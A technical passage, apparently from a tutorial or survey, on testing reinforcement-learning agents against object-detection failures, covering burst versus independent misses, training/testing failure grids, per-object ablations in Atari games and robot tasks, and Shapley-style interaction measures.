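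A front end can detect an object in every frame and still lose track of its identity. In their 2020 driving tests, Piazzoni and colleagues gave the car perfect detections of a pedestrian crossing the road, with recall always at 100%, but made the software treat the pedestrian as a new object with a chosen probability. A new object has no earlier position, so the software could not compute its velocity. Safety fell as the probability rose, and when it approached 0.5, the car did not predict the pedestrian's path and failed to brake.

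### Two ways to time missed detections

The miss rate p alone does not determine how long an object stays missing. Suppose p = 0.2 and the program chooses at random, independently on each step, whether the ball is missing. A missing ball then has an 80% chance of returning on the next step. A burst, or run of consecutive missing steps, therefore has length k with probability 0.2ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.8 and lasts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 steps on average. The probability that the ball is missing on a given step and the next four is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032.

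A two-state Markov model produces longer bursts at the same miss rate. On each step the object is either visible or missing, and the chance of a change depends only on its current state. The model needs two probabilities:

- s, the chance that a missing object stays missing on the next step
- g, the chance that a visible object goes missing on the next step

A burst ends on each step with probability 1 − s, so its average length is 1 / (1 − s). An average of 10 steps requires s = 0.9. To find g, note that in the long run the object must disappear as often as it returns:

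(1 − p)g = p(1 − s).

With p = 0.2 and s = 0.9, this becomes 0.8g = 0.02, so g = 0.025. The probability that the ball is missing on a given step and the next four is 0.2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.13, about 400 times as high as with independent misses.

The object should start each episode missing with probability p, because otherwise the early steps have too few misses. Some combinations of miss rate and average burst length are impossible because g cannot exceed 1. For example, a 90% miss rate requires an average burst of at least nine steps. Misses are independent when s = g = p.

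### What each pattern does to the ball in Pong

The two patterns hide the ball equally often, but they affect a policy that receives two frames very differently.

| At a miss rate of 20% | Independent misses | Bursts averaging 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Missing steps per 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Separate bursts per 1,000 steps | 160 | 20 |
| Bursts of five steps or more, per 1,000 steps | 0.3 | 13 |
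| Ball in both of the policy's frames | 64% | 78% |
| Ball in only one frame | 32% | 4% |
| Ball in neither frame | 4% | 18% |

When misses are independent, the policy more often lacks one of the two ball positions it needs to compute velocity. But it usually has both again within a few steps, and the ball moves only a pixel or two in that time. When misses come in bursts, the policy has both positions more often, but it goes for long stretches without any report of the ball.

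A long burst of misses may do no harm while the ball is travelling away from the agent, but it can do harm just before the ball reaches the paddle. For example, a ball at (121, 100) reaches the paddle's column 19 steps later. The chance that it is missing for all of the last 10 steps is 0.2 × 0.9⁹, or about 8%, with bursts and about one in 10 million with independent misses. In those 10 steps the ball moves 10 pixels vertically, more than half the paddle's height, and it may also bounce off a wall.

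An agent with memory should cope easily with short gaps, so testing it only with independent misses could make its memory seem more reliable than it is. OC-STORM remembers 16 steps. With the burst model, its memory would contain no sighting of the ball on about 4% of steps (0.2 × 0.9¹⁵). With independent misses, this would essentially never happen.

A test report should also give burst lengths in both frames and agent steps, because an agent may not act on every frame. OC-STORM acts on every fourth frame, so a 10-frame detection failure affects only two or three of its decisions, while a 10-step burst lasts 40 frames.

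### Whether burst length changes the result

The best evidence on timing comes from driving software, not from a reinforcement-learning agent. Piazzoni and colleagues (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle to a red light. They used the two-state model to make the vehicle ahead disappear from the object list, and varied the miss rate separately from the average time in each state (up to 10 seconds). The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then levelled off. The longest gap in detection during a run had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short.

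This makes sense for a car following another, because the vehicle ahead is always in its path and any sighting is enough to keep it braking. The test with lost identities suggests that short, frequent gaps could be worse in a task that depends on velocity.

*Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) describes simulated control tasks in which a reinforcement-learning agent receives its observations over a radio link with good and bad periods. Bad periods last 10 steps on average, and in the harsher version the link loses 70% of observations during them. A standard agent lost more than 30% of its performance in 10 of 25 tasks when observations went missing.

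However, some observations still arrive during the bad periods, so the runs of lost observations are short. Based on the published probabilities, they average about 2.2 steps in the harsher version and 1.4 in the milder one. The harsher version also loses more observations, about 7% against 4.5%, so its larger drop in performance could come from the higher loss rate, the longer runs or both. To isolate the effect of timing, a tester has to change the burst length and keep the miss rate fixed.

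### How long real detectors lose an object

Detection failures often persist because their causes do. A car hidden behind a truck stays hidden until one of them moves, and dim light affects many frames in a row. Tracking software can also lengthen a short failure. *Albireo* (2026) explains that a detector may miss a visible object for one frame because of blur, partial occlusion or a change in lighting. Some trackers then delete the object and require several new detections before they report it again. If a tracker needs three, a one-frame miss becomes a three-frame gap in its output.

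Albireo keeps reporting a recently confident detection for up to two frames in which the detector misses the object. In pilot tests, keeping it for five or eight frames lowered accuracy because old boxes stayed in the report after they were no longer correct. The tracker's settings therefore determine whether the policy receives no position for a lost object or an outdated one.

Small objects are especially prone to broken tracks. In *Following the Flow*, Guo, Cai and Quan (2026) tested how well detectors found drones averaging 6.8 by 5.4 pixels, not much larger than Pong's ball. Their method found 92% of the targets, compared with 78% for the best earlier method. In their sample recordings, even the better earlier methods left breaks in a drone's path. A tester can use the longest break in a detector's output as a worst case. It can't serve as the average burst length in a Markov model,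 because the longest break tends to grow with the length of the video.

Robot studies often don't model outages that are correlated over time. Noronha and Liang (2025) observe in *MEMBOT* that most earlier work has this gap, though their own tests also drop observations independently at each step.

A tester can measure both probabilities from a detector's output. Suppose the ball is on screen for 1,000 frames and the detector misses it in 200 of them. If another miss follows 180 of those 200, then s = 180 / 200 = 0.9. If a miss follows 20 of the 800 frames in which the detector found the ball, then g = 20 / 800 = 0.025. Independent misses are a fair imitation of the detector when s is close to the overall miss rate. Here s is 0.9 and the overall miss rate is 0.2, so the misses come in bursts that independent misses would not reproduce.

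In 2023, Piazzoni and colleagues applied this method to Apollo's vision software on recorded drives. They estimated separate probabilities for each zone around the car and for four levels of occlusion, because distant or hidden objects are harder to detect. The recordings had true object positions only twice a second, so the method could not capture gaps shorter than half a second. In Pong, a tester could estimate separate probabilities for a ball near a paddle and a ball in open space, because a detector that mostly loses the ball near the agent's paddle would do more damage than its overall miss rate suggests.

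In the Markov model, one-step bursts are always the most common, even when the average burst lasts 10 steps. If a detector's real failures cluster around a typical length, such as the time a ball takes to pass behind an obstacle, replaying recorded failures is more realistic.

The table lists the main errors a tester can inject, with a method for each.

| Error | How to inject it | What it imitates |
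|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | Blank the object with probability p on each step | A detector whose confidence hovers around its threshold |
| Bursts of misses | Use the two-state model, with s and g from a real detector | Occlusion, or a tracker that has dropped the object |
| Blank report | Blank all objects on the same step | A dropped camera frame |
| Jittering position | Add new noise of a few pixels on each step | Unstable box edges |
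| Persistent displacement | Carry part of each error over to the next step | A box that covers only part of the object |
| False detection | Add an entry and keep it for a chosen number of steps | Background that resembles an object |
| Wrong class | Change the object's label, or swap two objects' entries | A detector that confuses similar objects |
| Lost identity | Keep the current position but delete the earlier ones | A tracker that treats a known object as new |
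| Split object | Replace one entry with two, each covering half the object | A detector that reports parts as separate objects |
| Late report | Give the policy the report from several steps earlier | A slow detector or network |

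## Choosing whether failures occur in training, in testing or in both

A tester can inject any of these errors during training, during testing, or both. Training with failures lets the agent practice coping with them but also gives it poorer data to learn from, so the same miss rate can lead to very different returns depending on when the failures occur.

Each experiment has a failure rate in training, a, and a failure rate in testing, b. R(a, b) is the mean test return of an agent trained at rate a and tested at rate b. These values form a grid with a row for each training rate and a column for each test rate. The two rates are equal on the diagonal.

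Published experiments differ in when failures occur. In *BlendRL*, Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) hid objects only in testing. In the Pacman study that also tested false detections, Mu and colleagues removed objects only in training. In *ManiBox*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot's policy at one failure rate and tested it at many. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) blanked whole Atari screens when testing agents, some of which had trained with blanks and others without.

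| Experiment | Failures in training | Failures in testing | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shindo and colleagues, three Atari games | None | 10–50% of objects | How does an unprepared agent cope? |
| Hausknecht and Stone, nine Atari games | None | A range of rates | The same |
| Tan and colleagues, robot grasping | 30% of boxes | 0–100% of boxes | How far does practice at one rate carry over to others? |
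| Hausknecht and Stone, Pong | 50% of screens | A range of rates | The same |
| Mu and colleagues, Pacman | 10, 50 or 90% of objects | None | Can a policy learn from incomplete lists? |
| Zhang and colleagues, OC-STORM | Four rates | Same as in training | How does an agent cope with failures it has always had? |

### Objects hidden only in testing

The BlendRL agent has two policies. A neural network acts on the pixels and handles quick reactions, such as dodging. A set of logical rules acts on the object list and handles navigation, such as going up when the player is on a ladder. On each step, a blending module computes a weight β between 0 and 1 and combines the two policies:

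π = β · π_neural + (1 − β) · π_logic.

The blending module also uses the object list. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and shoots sharks. The module's main rules for this game raise β when an enemy or a missile is close. The program scores each of these rules by multiplying a measure of closeness by a number that shows whether the object is present. For a hidden shark this number is 0, so the rule has no effect even if the shark is about to hit the submarine. As a result, β falls and the logic policy takes over.

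The logic policy has no rule for fighting a shark. A language model wrote its rules, and Shindo and colleagues deliberately did not tell the model that the player can shoot, because they wanted to see whether the network would make up for missing knowledge. The network still receives the shark in the pixels, but the missed detection harms the agent by shifting most of the weight from the network to the logic policy. Suppose the network would fire with probability 0.9 and the logic policy with probability 0.05. The agent fires with probability 0.815 when the network's weight, β, is 0.9, but only 0.135 when β is 0.1.

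Shindo and colleagues trained agents on complete lists of objects in Kangaroo, Seaquest and Donkey Kong, where the agents scored 12,619, 4,204 and 3,541 respectively. They then hid objects with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 and averaged the results over 10 episodes. Performance fell significantly. Returns generally fell more than episode lengths, but episodes in Seaquest also became much shorter.

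Shindo and colleagues attribute the losses to the choice of the wrong policy. The shorter Seaquest episodes fit this explanation, because a submarine that does not react to sharks soon sinks. But the oxygen gauge is also in the object list, and the rule for surfacing depends on it. If the test hid the gauge too, some submarines may have run out of air. Recording how each episode ended would help separate the two causes.

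A more direct check would hide objects from the blending module while the logic policy keeps the complete list. Another check would repeat the test with a blending module that uses pixels. Shindo and colleagues built such a module for a different comparison, in which it scored less than half as much as the rule-based module in Kangaroo and Seaquest. If hiding objects reduced its score by a smaller percentage than the rule-based module's, that would support their explanation.

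They also write that training with noise would obviously make the agents more robust, but they did not test this. Such training could not make a hidden shark reappear in the list, but it might still help by giving the network more control when the list shows no enemy, or by teaching it to navigate.

### A robot policy that had already practised

Tan and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up an apple. A detector looks for the apple in the images from three cameras, and the policy receives the coordinates of the resulting boxes along with the positions of the robot's joints. At test time, they replaced boxes with zeros at ratios from 0 to 1. They summarise the success rate, in per cent, with a fitted curve:

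y = 92.23 · exp(−(x − 0.09)² / (2 · 0.41²)),

where x is the share of boxes masked. The curve gives these values:

| Share of boxes masked | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the fitted curve | 90% | 81% | 69% | 56% | 30% | 8% |

On the fitted curve, success has fallen by 21 percentage points when 40% of the visual information is lost, and it falls most steeply at 50%. The curve has no threshold at 40%, although Tan and colleagues conclude that the policy withstands losses up to that level and that success drops steeply beyond it.

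The policy in this test had trained with a mask ratio of 0.3, so its results belong in the 0.3 row of the grid. Success stays fairly high up to about that ratio and then falls faster, which might mean that training with masked objects protects a policy only up to roughly the ratio it trained at. To establish this, a tester would have to train policies at other ratios, such as 0.1 and 0.5, and check whether the faster fall begins near each policy's training ratio.

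The task also made missing boxes easier to tolerate. The policy contains an LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates on every step, so it can use earlier sightings of the apple, which stay correct until the robot moves it. Having three cameras also helps, because Tan and colleagues prove that two boxes are enough to locate a sphere. If the program masks each camera's box independently at a ratio of 0.4, at least two boxes remain on 65% of steps, and all three are missing on only 6% (0.4³). A mask ratio of 0.4 is therefore much milder than a 40% miss rate for the ball in Pong.

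Tan and colleagues also compared policies that had trained with and without masks, and describe no added masking in these tests:

| Where the apple could be | Trained with masks | Trained without masks |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed point | 100% | 100% |
| 5 cm cube | 83% | 79% |
| 10 cm cube | 98% | 65% |
| 20 cm cube | 88% | 71% |
| Full workspace | 88% | 69% |

Training with injected failures helped even in tests without them. One possible reason is that the detector sometimes misses the apple on its own, for example when it is behind the gripper, so some failures still occurred in these tests. Masking may also have stopped the policy from relying too heavily on one camera. Each success rate comes from 48 attempts, which gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points for rates near 80%. The difference for the 5 cm cube could therefore be due to chance, but this is less likely for the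 larger differences.

The comparison does not show how much training with masks contributed to the policy's tolerance of masks in testing. To measure that, Tan and colleagues would have had to test the other policy across the same range of mask ratios.

### Incomplete lists only in training

Mu and colleagues removed 10, 50 or 90% of the detected objects from a Pacman policy's training data, then tested the policy with nothing removed. A policy trained to imitate a teacher still played reasonably well after training with half the objects missing, and it coped with boards that had more dots than those in training. When they trained the same kind of network by reinforcement learning with half the objects missing, it did not learn a reasonably good policy.

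A likely reason is that only the imitating policy learned from reliable labels. The teacher acted on the full image, and Mu and colleagues labelled each of 60,000 images with the teacher's Q-value for every action, its estimate of the total future reward after taking that action. Removing a dot from the student's list did not change these labels, so errors from random omissions could partly average out.

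Many of the inputs were also complete. A scene with Pacman and two dots contains three objects. If the program removes each one independently with probability 0.5, all three remain 12.5% of the time, which would be about 7,500 of 60,000 such scenes. If the probability were 0.9, only about 60 scenes would be complete.

The reinforcement-learning version used DQN, a method in which the network learns Q-values from its own experience. It trains the network towards the target

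y = r + γ · max Q(o′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, a′ ranges over the possible next actions, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If a dot is missing from o′, the network's estimate of future reward may be wrong, and the error enters the target for the current step. Rewards also seem erratic, because Pacman sometimes gains a point where the list shows no dot. Moreover, the agent has to collect its own experience while half the objects are missing, whereas the student learns from the games of a competent teacher.

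These explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not isolate them. As in their test of false detections, Mu and colleagues give no result for the same network trained by DQN on complete lists, so some of the difficulty may come from training this type of network by reinforcement learning rather than from the incomplete lists.

They attribute the imitating policy's success partly to the game itself. Pacman can usually do well by heading for a nearby dot, so missing a distant one rarely changes the best action. Another of their tasks, adding up the handwritten digits in an image, requires detecting every digit. The detector found about 94% of the digits, but a policy trained on its output got only 29% of test images right when the background was a photograph from one standard collection. Accuracy rose to 51% when training gave less weight to images that were hard to fit, typically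 those in which the detector had missed a digit. Even a low miss rate in training can therefore do harm if each omission makes the correct answer impossible to work out.

### Flickering Atari screens

Hausknecht and Stone made Pong partially observable by blanking the whole screen with probability 0.5 on each step. They trained three pixel-based agents on this "flickering" version. Two were DQN agents, one receiving the last 4 frames and the other the last 10. The third received one frame at a time but had an LSTM, which they trained over sequences of 10 steps.

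The agent with the LSTM averaged 12.1 points, while a DQN agent without one averaged −9.9. Receiving ten frames instead of four helped DQN, but it still struggled to score above zero. Two sightings of the ball are usually enough to work out its velocity, and at least two of the last ten screens are visible 99% of the time, compared with 69% for the last four. So the ten-frame agent had the information it needed but did not learn to use it well.

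Hausknecht and Stone then tested the trained agents at other blanking rates. The LSTM agent kept improving as more screens became visible and played almost perfectly when it saw all of them. The ten-frame DQN agent did best when it saw a slightly larger share of screens than in training, and got worse as visibility rose further.

Its training probably explains this. With half the screens blank, all ten frames were visible only once in 1,024 steps, so an uninterrupted view was almost new to the agent. The LSTM agent received one screen at a time, and half of those it saw in training were complete. A tester who trains an agent with failures should therefore also test it without them, because better vision may hurt its performance.

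Hausknecht and Stone also examined what happened inside the networks during a gap. They recorded ten games of flickering Pong, then ran the same games through the network with every screen visible. For each step after i blank screens in a row, they calculated

loss ratio = E(h_visible, h_blank) / E(h_blank, h_last seen).

h is the list of activations in one layer of the network, and E is a measure of squared distance. The numerator compares the network's state during the gap with the state it would have had if it had seen everything. The denominator measures how far the state has moved since the last visible screen. A ratio of 0 would mean that the network had inferred everything that mattered. The LSTM agent had a lower ratio than DQN at every gap length. Its state during a gap was about as far from the fully informed state as from the state at the last visible screen, so it had inferred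 only part of what it missed. The same check works for an agent that acts on object features, because the tester can replay a recorded game with the complete list of objects.

Hausknecht and Stone trained agents on normal screens in nine other games and added the flicker only in testing. Agents with and without an LSTM lost a large share of their scores, but the LSTM agent kept more of its score at every flicker rate. Memory therefore helped somewhat even when the agent hadn't trained with gaps.

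They also trained separate agents on flickering versions of these nine games. The scores of these agents and the scores on normal screens give two diagonal cells for each game, R(0, 0) and R(0.5, 0.5).

| Game | LSTM, normal | LSTM, flickering | DQN, normal | DQN, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,032 | 1,070 | 1,010 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 618 | 6,923 | 1,686 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 414 | 519 | 436 |
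| Ms. Pacman | 2,048 | 1,739 | 2,363 | 1,824 |

Losing half the screens made almost no difference in Asteroids, but in Beam Rider both agents lost more than three-quarters of their scores. In Frostbite, DQN lost only 16% and the LSTM agent lost 86%. This doesn't show that DQN was more robust, because it had never learned to play the game well, and the two agents ended at about the same score. Across all ten flickering games, neither type of agent had a consistent advantage, and Hausknecht and Stone call Pong an outlier.

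These results come from pixel agents from 2015 and failures that hide every object at once. The experiment tested Pong agents trained with flicker both with and without it, and did the same for agents trained without flicker on other games. It did not run both comparisons on the same game.

### Recent studies that vary training and testing

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) varies both training and testing conditions for models that predict whether a driver is about to change lanes. The study trained some models on clean data and others on data with missing observations, then tested them at a range of dropout rates, with observations missing independently or in bursts. Training on data with gaps helped most at high dropout rates. Filling each gap with the last known value gave the best results at every rate and with both kinds of gap.

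One type of model became more accurate as more observations went missing, because it worked poorly with large numbers of inputs. As with the ten-frame DQN agent, a test that started at a high failure rate would have hidden how poorly the model handled complete information.

Unlike a predictor's mistakes, an agent's mistakes change what it observes next. If an agent misses a ball or takes a wrong turn, it may end up in a situation it rarely met in training, where it makes further mistakes. The benefit of training with detection failures could therefore be quite different for an agent than for a predictor, even if the failures follow the same pattern.

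*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) compares normal training with training that randomly masks some inputs or encoded features, using agents with world models on six simulated navigation and driving tasks. Masking slowed early learning, but the final scores were similar or slightly higher and varied less. Short training runs may therefore make failures in training seem more harmful than they are.

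### Filling the grid on a small budget

Training an agent usually takes far more computation than testing it, so adding a training failure rate (a row in the grid) adds more work than adding a test failure rate (a column). A grid with five training rates and three runs per rate needs 15 training runs. With two training rates it needs only six, and the tester can still test every agent at as many failure rates as needed. For an agent whose vision system misses an important object on 20% of steps, the procedure could be as follows.

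1. Choose one type of error, one signal for a missing object and one average burst length, and use them in both training and testing.
2. Train three agents with complete lists and three at a 20% miss rate, all for the same number of steps.
3. Stop learning and keep the final version of each agent.
4. Test all six agents at miss rates of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40%, with the same set of starting positions and random seeds for each agent.
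5. Average the episodes for each agent, then average the three agents in each row. Report the individual agents' results too.

The first step includes defining the failure rate. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) describes its rate as the probability that a rollout, or attempt at a task, has missing observations. On its hard tasks, success was 48% at a rate of 0.35 and 46% at 0.70. These rates cannot share an axis with per-step miss rates because they do not measure how much of each attempt the failures affected.

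Keeping the final version of an agent, rather than the best-scoring one, avoids a bias in the baseline. Hausknecht and Stone evaluated their agents over 10 episodes every 50,000 training iterations and used the highest-scoring policies for the flicker tests. The highest of many noisy averages is probably high partly by luck. If a tester uses that same average as the failure-free score, later tests will seem to show a loss even if the failures do no harm. A tester who prefers to keep the best version can avoid this bias by measuring its failure-free score again on new episodes.

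Testing low failure rates is important because performance can collapse early. In a simulated plate-sliding task, the agents that Noronha and Liang tested lost 6–12% of their success rate when 5% of observations were missing, about half at 20%, and about 91% at 50%. Testing only at 0 and 50% would have shown the collapse but not where it began. In a drawer-closing task, one of the same agents scored higher with failures than without them at nine of the ten rates. If performance doesn't drop at any tested rate, the tester should therefore check that the task needs the missing information before calling the agent robust.

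The following grid for Pong uses invented returns, and omits the 5% column for brevity.

| | Tested at 0% | Tested at 10% | Tested at 20% | Tested at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained at 0%** | 20 | 13 | 2 | −14 |
| **Trained at 20%** | 17 | 16 | 14 | 4 |

Each row shows how one set of trained agents responds when the vision system changes. The top row applies if a reliable system might suddenly deteriorate. In that row, a 20% miss rate lowers performance by 18 points. The second row shows how agents trained with a 20% miss rate perform when vision is better or worse.

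Each column shows how agents trained at different failure rates perform with the same vision system. Training with failures gains 12 points in the 20% column but loses 3 in the first, so it is a poor choice here if the vision system will almost never fail. The best agent in a column may have trained at a different failure rate from the one it is tested at, but the table would need more rows to show this.

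**The diagonal** shows how performance depends on the quality of the vision system when each agent trains with the system it will use. Here the return falls from 20 to 14. The first column helps to explain this loss:

R(0, 0) − R(b, b) = [R(0, 0) − R(b, 0)] + [R(b, 0) − R(b, b)].

With b = 20%, the agent loses 3 of the 6 points because it learned a worse policy and the other 3 because it lacks information during play. It recovers only the latter 3 when it receives every object again. This division is approximate, because complete object lists may be unfamiliar to an agent that trained with gaps, as they seem to have been for the ten-frame DQN agent. In that case, the loss attributed to missing information can even be negative.

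If the budget allows three more training runs, the tester could add a row for another training rate. A 40% row would show whether the fall in the second row shifts with the training rate. A 10% row would be more useful to a team that expects to improve its detector and wants to know whether the agent would then need retraining.

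## Testing which objects the agent cannot do without

An agent may need some objects far more than others, but an average miss rate or a single recall figure does not show which objects the vision system missed. To find out which misses matter, a tester can remove one object at a time from the vision system's report and keep all the others.

### Hiding one type of object at a time in Frostbite

In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Lake (2020) trained agents on Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo before freezing to death. Some animals are dangerous, and others are food worth bonus points. For every frame, the agents received eight masks, each marking where one type of object was. Some agents received only the masks, and others also received the screen's pixels.

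Davidson and Lake trained 10 agents of each kind with all the masks. They then set one mask at a time to zero and tested each agent over 10 episodes, which gave 100 scores for each combination of zeroed mask and kind of agent.

- Hiding the player, the land, the ice floes or the igloo reduced scores drastically.
- Hiding the dangerous animals did much less harm. The bear mattered less than the others, which Davidson and Lake attribute to its later appearance in the game.
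- Hiding the edible animals made scores more variable, and raised the median score of the agents that had only masks.

Davidson and Lake explain the last result as a conflict between short-term and long-term reward. An agent that sees a fish may go after the bonus, while one that doesn't keeps building the igloo, which is worth more in the long run. An object that gives reward can therefore still distract the agent from a better strategy.

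The agents that also received pixels lost about as much as the others, although every hidden object was still visible on the screen. They had learned to rely on the masks, and a second source of information protects an agent only if the agent has learned to use it.

A tester should also record how often each object appears. If most episodes end before the bear arrives, hiding it cannot change their scores, so the average loss is small even if the bear is deadly to an agent that cannot see it. Comparing only the episodes that reach the bear, or starting episodes at that point, would give a fairer estimate. A better agent might also lose more when the bear is hidden, because it reaches the bear more often.

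### Removing an object for the whole of training

In an appendix to the OC-STORM paper, Zhang and colleagues removed some of the annotated objects from the input of agents that learned from object vectors alone. Removing the object the player controls caused a large drop in performance, and tracking more objects generally helped. But tracking some objects, such as the brick wall in Breakout, seemed to make performance worse. Breakout is a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

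Zhang and colleagues blame the vision system, which treats the whole wall as one object. Current video segmentation models are not very sensitive to small changes within an object, so the wall's vector may barely change when the ball knocks out a brick. The agent receives an extra vector that contains little information about which bricks remain, and the world model still has to learn to reconstruct and predict it.

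This explanation is plausible, but the appendix does not test it. A tester could replace the wall's vector with a list of the remaining bricks, taken from the game's internal state. If the agent then did better with the wall than without it, the vector would be the problem. If the wall still made performance worse, it might be a distraction, like the edible animals in Frostbite.

An agent trained without an object can learn a strategy that does not need it, but an agent that loses the object after training has to use the strategy it already has. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this difference for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on normal images to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the input with a constant value. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way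 reached 63.53%, so most of the original loss came from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

Retraining also has a drawback, because it produces a different model. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that a model may leave informative features unused when other features carry the same information. If two objects carry the same information and the agent relies on one of them, a new agent trained without that object can use the other and perform just as well. This could happen in Pong with agents that rely on the opponent's paddle. The result would show that the task does not require the object, but not that the original agent can do without it.

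| When the object is missing | Published example | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of training and testing | Zhang and colleagues, Breakout's wall | Can an agent learn to play without this object? |
| All of testing, but not training | Davidson and Lake, Frostbite | Does this agent rely on the object? |
| Some steps of testing | Hausknecht and Stone, whole Atari screens | Can this agent cope when the object drops out now and then? |

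An object's rank can change from one row to the next. Frostbite's land was among the most important objects when it was hidden for the whole test, but land does not move, so an agent that remembers where it is should lose little if the detector misses it for a few steps. The object that the player controls may also be easier to do without for a short time than the OC-STORM result suggests. OC-STORM's world model receives the agent's own actions, so it could in principle work out where the paddle has moved since the last sighting. It could not do this for the opponent in Boxing, because it does not receive the opponent's actions. A tester preparing for a detector that occasionally misses objects should therefore rank the objects by how much occasional misses lower the agent's score.

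### Objects that can stand in for each other

Dropping objects one at a time can make two important objects look unimportant if either can replace the other. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example with a self-driving car. At a junction, a sign shows an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The car gets 10 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each move. Turning left takes it to the destination, for a return of 9, while turning right takes it off the map, for a return of −1.

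The car's policy is to turn left if it detects either the arrow or the distance, because either is enough to identify the junction. If it detects neither, it picks a direction at random, and the expected return is (9 − 1) / 2 = 4.

| Hidden from the car | Expected return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| Arrow | 9 | 0 |
| Distance | 9 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 5 |

Testing each feature alone would suggest that the car needs neither. To detect this, a tester can compare the loss L from dropping two objects together with the sum of their separate losses:

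I(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B).

Here I = 5 − 0 − 0 = 5. A positive value means that each object partly makes up for the loss of the other. A negative value can mean that the two objects are useful only together. In Pong, for example, an agent that cannot see the ball has little use for the position of its own paddle. But the value can also be negative because the score has reached its minimum. If losing the ball already takes the agent to −21, losing the paddle as well cannot lower the score further. Using miss rates that cause only moderate losses avoids this problem.

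The two objects should also go missing on the same steps, because independent misses rarely coincide.

Beechey and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among players, to divide the loss between features. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed. The arrow raises the return from 4 to 9 if it is revealed first, a contribution of 5, and adds nothing if it is revealed second. Its Shapley value is therefore (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5, and so is the distance's. The two values add up to the total loss of 5, but they do not show that losing only one feature is harmless, so the loss from removing each feature separately is more informative for a failure test.

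### Ranking the objects

The procedure for a finished agent is as follows.

1. Measure its return with complete lists over many episodes.
2. Drop each object alone at several miss rates, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100%, and leave all the others in place.
3. Drop each pair of objects on the same steps, at the same miss rates.
4. Rank the objects and pairs by the loss at one chosen miss rate, and report how much the scores vary between episodes and between agents.
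5. Plot a degradation curve for each object, showing performance against its miss rate, beside the average curve.

With n objects there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of one or more missing objects.

| Objects | Pairs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 8 | 28 | 255 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |

OC-STORM uses between two and four annotated objects in each Atari game, so a tester could try every combination. Frostbite has eight masks, so testing each mask and each pair takes 36 conditions. Running 100 episodes per condition at each of five miss rates would take 18,000 episodes but no new training. Removing objects throughout training, with three runs per condition, would require 108 training runs.

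If there are too many pairs to test, pairing only the objects with the largest separate losses could miss pairs like the one in the car example, where both features had a separate loss of zero. A quicker check is to drop all the apparently harmless objects together. If the return stays the same, they are probably not substitutes for one another, and the tester can skip those pairs. An object that improves the score when it is missing should stay out of the group, because its gain could hide a loss from removing the others.

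For agents that estimate the value of each action, there is also a quick way to get a first ranking. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes painting over one object at a time with the background colour and measuring the change in the agent's estimate:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₋ₒ, a).

Here Q is the agent's Q-value for action a, s is the original frame and s₋ₒ is the frame without object o. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of objects, and the tester can use recorded frames. The study calls an object "bad" if w is negative, so the estimate rises when the object disappears. The agent would not necessarily play better without that object. Hiding a shark may raise the estimate because the scene looks safe, even when the shark is about to kill the player. The estimates can also change without changing which action has the highest estimate. The tester should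 therefore also count how often the chosen action changes, and confirm the ranking by playing full episodes.

The average curve alone is a poor guide to which detector to choose or what to improve. The following losses for Pong are invented.

| Missing object | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% | Loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| Agent's paddle | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Opponent's paddle | 0 | 1 | 3 |
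| Average | 2.7 | 7 | 15.7 |

Suppose one detector misses the agent's paddle 40% of the time and the ball and the other paddle 10% of the time each. A second detector misses the ball 40% of the time and each paddle 10%. Both have an average miss rate of 20%. If the losses simply add up, which the pair tests can check, the agent loses 20 points with the first detector and 32 with the second. At any given miss rate, missing the ball loses the most points, but anyone using the first detector should start by improving its detection of the agent's paddle, which accounts for 14 of the 20 points.

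Even a separate miss rate for each object doesn't show whether the misses cluster at critical moments. Zhang and colleagues found that Cutie may lose an object that looks very different from its annotated examples, such as a boxer throwing a punch or a Pong paddle partly off the screen. A tester can measure how much the timing matters by dropping the boxer only during punches and comparing the result with that of dropping it equally often at random times.

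## Replacing simulated failures with weaker vision models

A tester can run the agent on real vision models of differing quality instead of injecting errors. The tester measures how well each model detects objects, has the agent play using the model's detections, and plots the agent's return against the model's detection score. Because the errors come from real detectors, the tester doesn't have to choose a miss rate or a burst length.

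The tester can produce vision models of varying quality by stopping a detector's training early, giving it fewer labelled examples or smaller images, or swapping in a different model. Giving the policy the ground-truth objects provides the upper end of the range. As with injected errors, the tester must decide whether to retrain the policy on each vision model's output or keep it fixed.

### One detector at four stages of training

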